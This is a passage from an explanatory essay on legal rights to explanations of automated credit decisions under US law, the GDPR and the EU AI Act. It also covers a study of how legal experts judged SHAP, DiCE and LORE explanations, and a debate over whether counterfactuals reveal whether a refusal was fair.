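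These are single cases. The trial with clients of a French robo-adviser covered thousands of real contracts but did not test whether the clients understood the chart. None of this evidence shows how well people understand the explanations companies send them.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires companies to disclose the "specific reasons" for refusing someone credit, according to Leben (2023). He adds that American companies do not necessarily owe people an explanation in other areas, such as hiring or medicine.

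Credit companies have traditionally told people which factors matter and left them to work out what to change. Leben's example is the classic FICO credit score, a linear model that weights payment history at 35 percent and amounts owed at 30 percent. A list of weights is useful here because a given change in one factor always has the same effect in a linear model. It would be less useful for the model in the loan example, which penalises debt more heavily at higher incomes.

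The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court considered what this means in a case about a customer in Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused the customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, summarises the ruling:

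- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.
- A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

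The judgment also requires the explanation to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to an extract quoted by the German website datenschutz notizen.

The refused loan applicant would therefore be entitled to more than the formula 20 + *I* − 0.05 × *I* × *D*. A counterfactual fits the Court's suggestion about changes in the data, but the Court said only that this information could be appropriate. A counterfactual that mentions debt alone also leaves out the lender's use of income. A waterfall plot names both features but might not help the applicant understand how the lender used them, since many people misread contributions. Because the ruling depends on what the person can understand, a lender that had never tested its chart on customers might find the chart hard to defend.

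Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

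Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right. It could matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those made without human involvement. Article 86 covers high-risk systems used for purposes such as credit scoring, recruitment, and life and health insurance pricing, but not medical diagnosis, so a patient screened by the device in the developer experiment would probably have no claim under it.

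It is uncertain whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers did not postpone Article 86. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly or public authorities use them. A bank that keeps its old model could therefore argue that Article 86 does not apply to it.

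### How legal experts judged the explanations

Before the Court's ruling, *The explanation dialogues* asked legal experts whether common explanations would satisfy the GDPR. Nine experts on the regulation and automated decisions completed a questionnaire, and six follow-up interviews were held. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as a bank's legal adviser and assessed explanations for two customers whom a model had refused credit, one based on a correct prediction and the other on a mistaken one.

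Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of these three local explanations: SHAP charts for the customer, a table of counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and rules from the program LORE. The LORE rules gave the reason for the refusal and a change that would have reversed it. The accompanying table summarises the experts' answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
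|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Generally no | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Evenly split | Evenly split | Strongly no |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE rules | 4 | Evenly split | No or unsure | Mixed |

The experts found the chart of the whole model confusing, partly because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert also suspected it was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of getting credit. Experts complained about the graphic design of the charts for a single customer and wanted more information about each feature. One called the explanation "too difficult for me".

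Each customer's explanation had two SHAP charts, one for each possible outcome, which may have added to the confusion. In a model with only two outcomes, anything that makes one more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount, so the second chart repeats the first with the directions reversed. A reader who does not know this could think the charts contradict each other.

Other objections would remain even with a better chart. In the interviews, some experts wanted a justification for the decision, including evidence that it was lawful. One pointed out that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a customer would want to make. A SHAP chart can show that debt lowered the score, but not whether the lender was entitled to count debt so heavily.

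Nine experts are too few to represent their profession, and they judged what customers would understand without testing any customers. One thought that customers could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation, because it would show them where to ask further questions. That standard is lower than the one the Court later set, but it is realistic for someone who can get help from a lawyer or consumer organisation.

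### Reasons or changes?

In 2017, when lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, Wachter and colleagues argued that companies should offer counterfactuals whether or not the law required them. They thought an explanation should help a person understand why a decision was made, contest it and learn what would have to change to get a better result. A counterfactual could do this without the company having to explain the model's internals, which non-specialists would struggle to follow and companies might want to keep secret.

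The case for counterfactuals is strongest when people want to learn what to change, though many people in the loan experiment wrongly assumed that coming close to the stated values would be enough. It is weaker when they want to contest a decision. Suppose again that a clerk typed the applicant's debt as 12 instead of 2. The counterfactual "if your debt had been 8 instead of 12" would reveal the error. But if the program changed income instead, the applicant would read "if your income had been 45 instead of 30" and not learn that the lender had the wrong debt. A waterfall plot would show the recorded values of both debt and income.

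Leben defends counterfactuals for a different reason, arguing that explanations matter to people subject to a decision because they provide evidence about whether it was fair. As partial support, he cites an experiment on credit decisions in which people were less satisfied with a decision tree that was easy to understand than with explanations that did not reveal how the model worked. The result fits his view that people want a justification more than a description of the model, but satisfaction ratings are weak evidence of what people need.

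His standard of fairness comes from liberal egalitarianism, a tradition in political philosophy. On this view, treating two people differently is justified only by features that were plausibly under their control. Two kinds of counterfactual are then useful as evidence:

- **Positive evidence** shows that a change within the person's control would have led to approval, such as a debt of 8.
- **Negative evidence** shows that changing an irrelevant characteristic, such as race, would not have led to approval.

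Leben concludes that feature importance is not essential, because it need not provide either kind of evidence. The applicant's bar of −7 for debt does not show how much less debt would have been enough for approval. A bar of zero for race also does not prove that race made no difference. If SHAP compares the applicant with a background case of the same race, the bar will be zero even if the model would have approved an otherwise identical applicant of another race. Leben also considers advice about future applications unnecessary, since a person can judge whether a past refusal was fair without knowing how to succeed next time.

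One reply uses Barocas and colleagues' distinction between justification and advice. The main reasons for a decision may include factors the person could not control. If a lender refused an applicant mainly because of age, the applicant would have good reason to object, even if paying off some debt would have led to approval. A counterfactual about debt alone would make the refusal look fair by Leben's standard. Negative evidence about age might expose the problem, but only if the lender chose to test age.

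Negative evidence can also mislead. Suppose a lender's model ignores race but gives low scores to applicants from a neighbourhood where most residents are Black. The lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that changing only their race would not have changed the decision. The applicant might conclude that race played no part, even though the model disadvantages Black applicants through their addresses.

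The experts in *The explanation dialogues* thought the DiCE counterfactuals were inadequate for checking whether a decision was fair. This only partly counts against Leben's proposal, because DiCE shows changes that would have led to approval and does not provide negative evidence. The nearest test of negative evidence is the credit risk survey by Liedeker and colleagues, in which slightly fewer people found "even if" counterfactuals understandable than ordinary ones. Those "even if" sentences were about the usual features of a credit application. A sentence about race could have a different effect, because an applicant told that "even if you had been white, we would have refused you" might well suspect that the lender had taken race into account.
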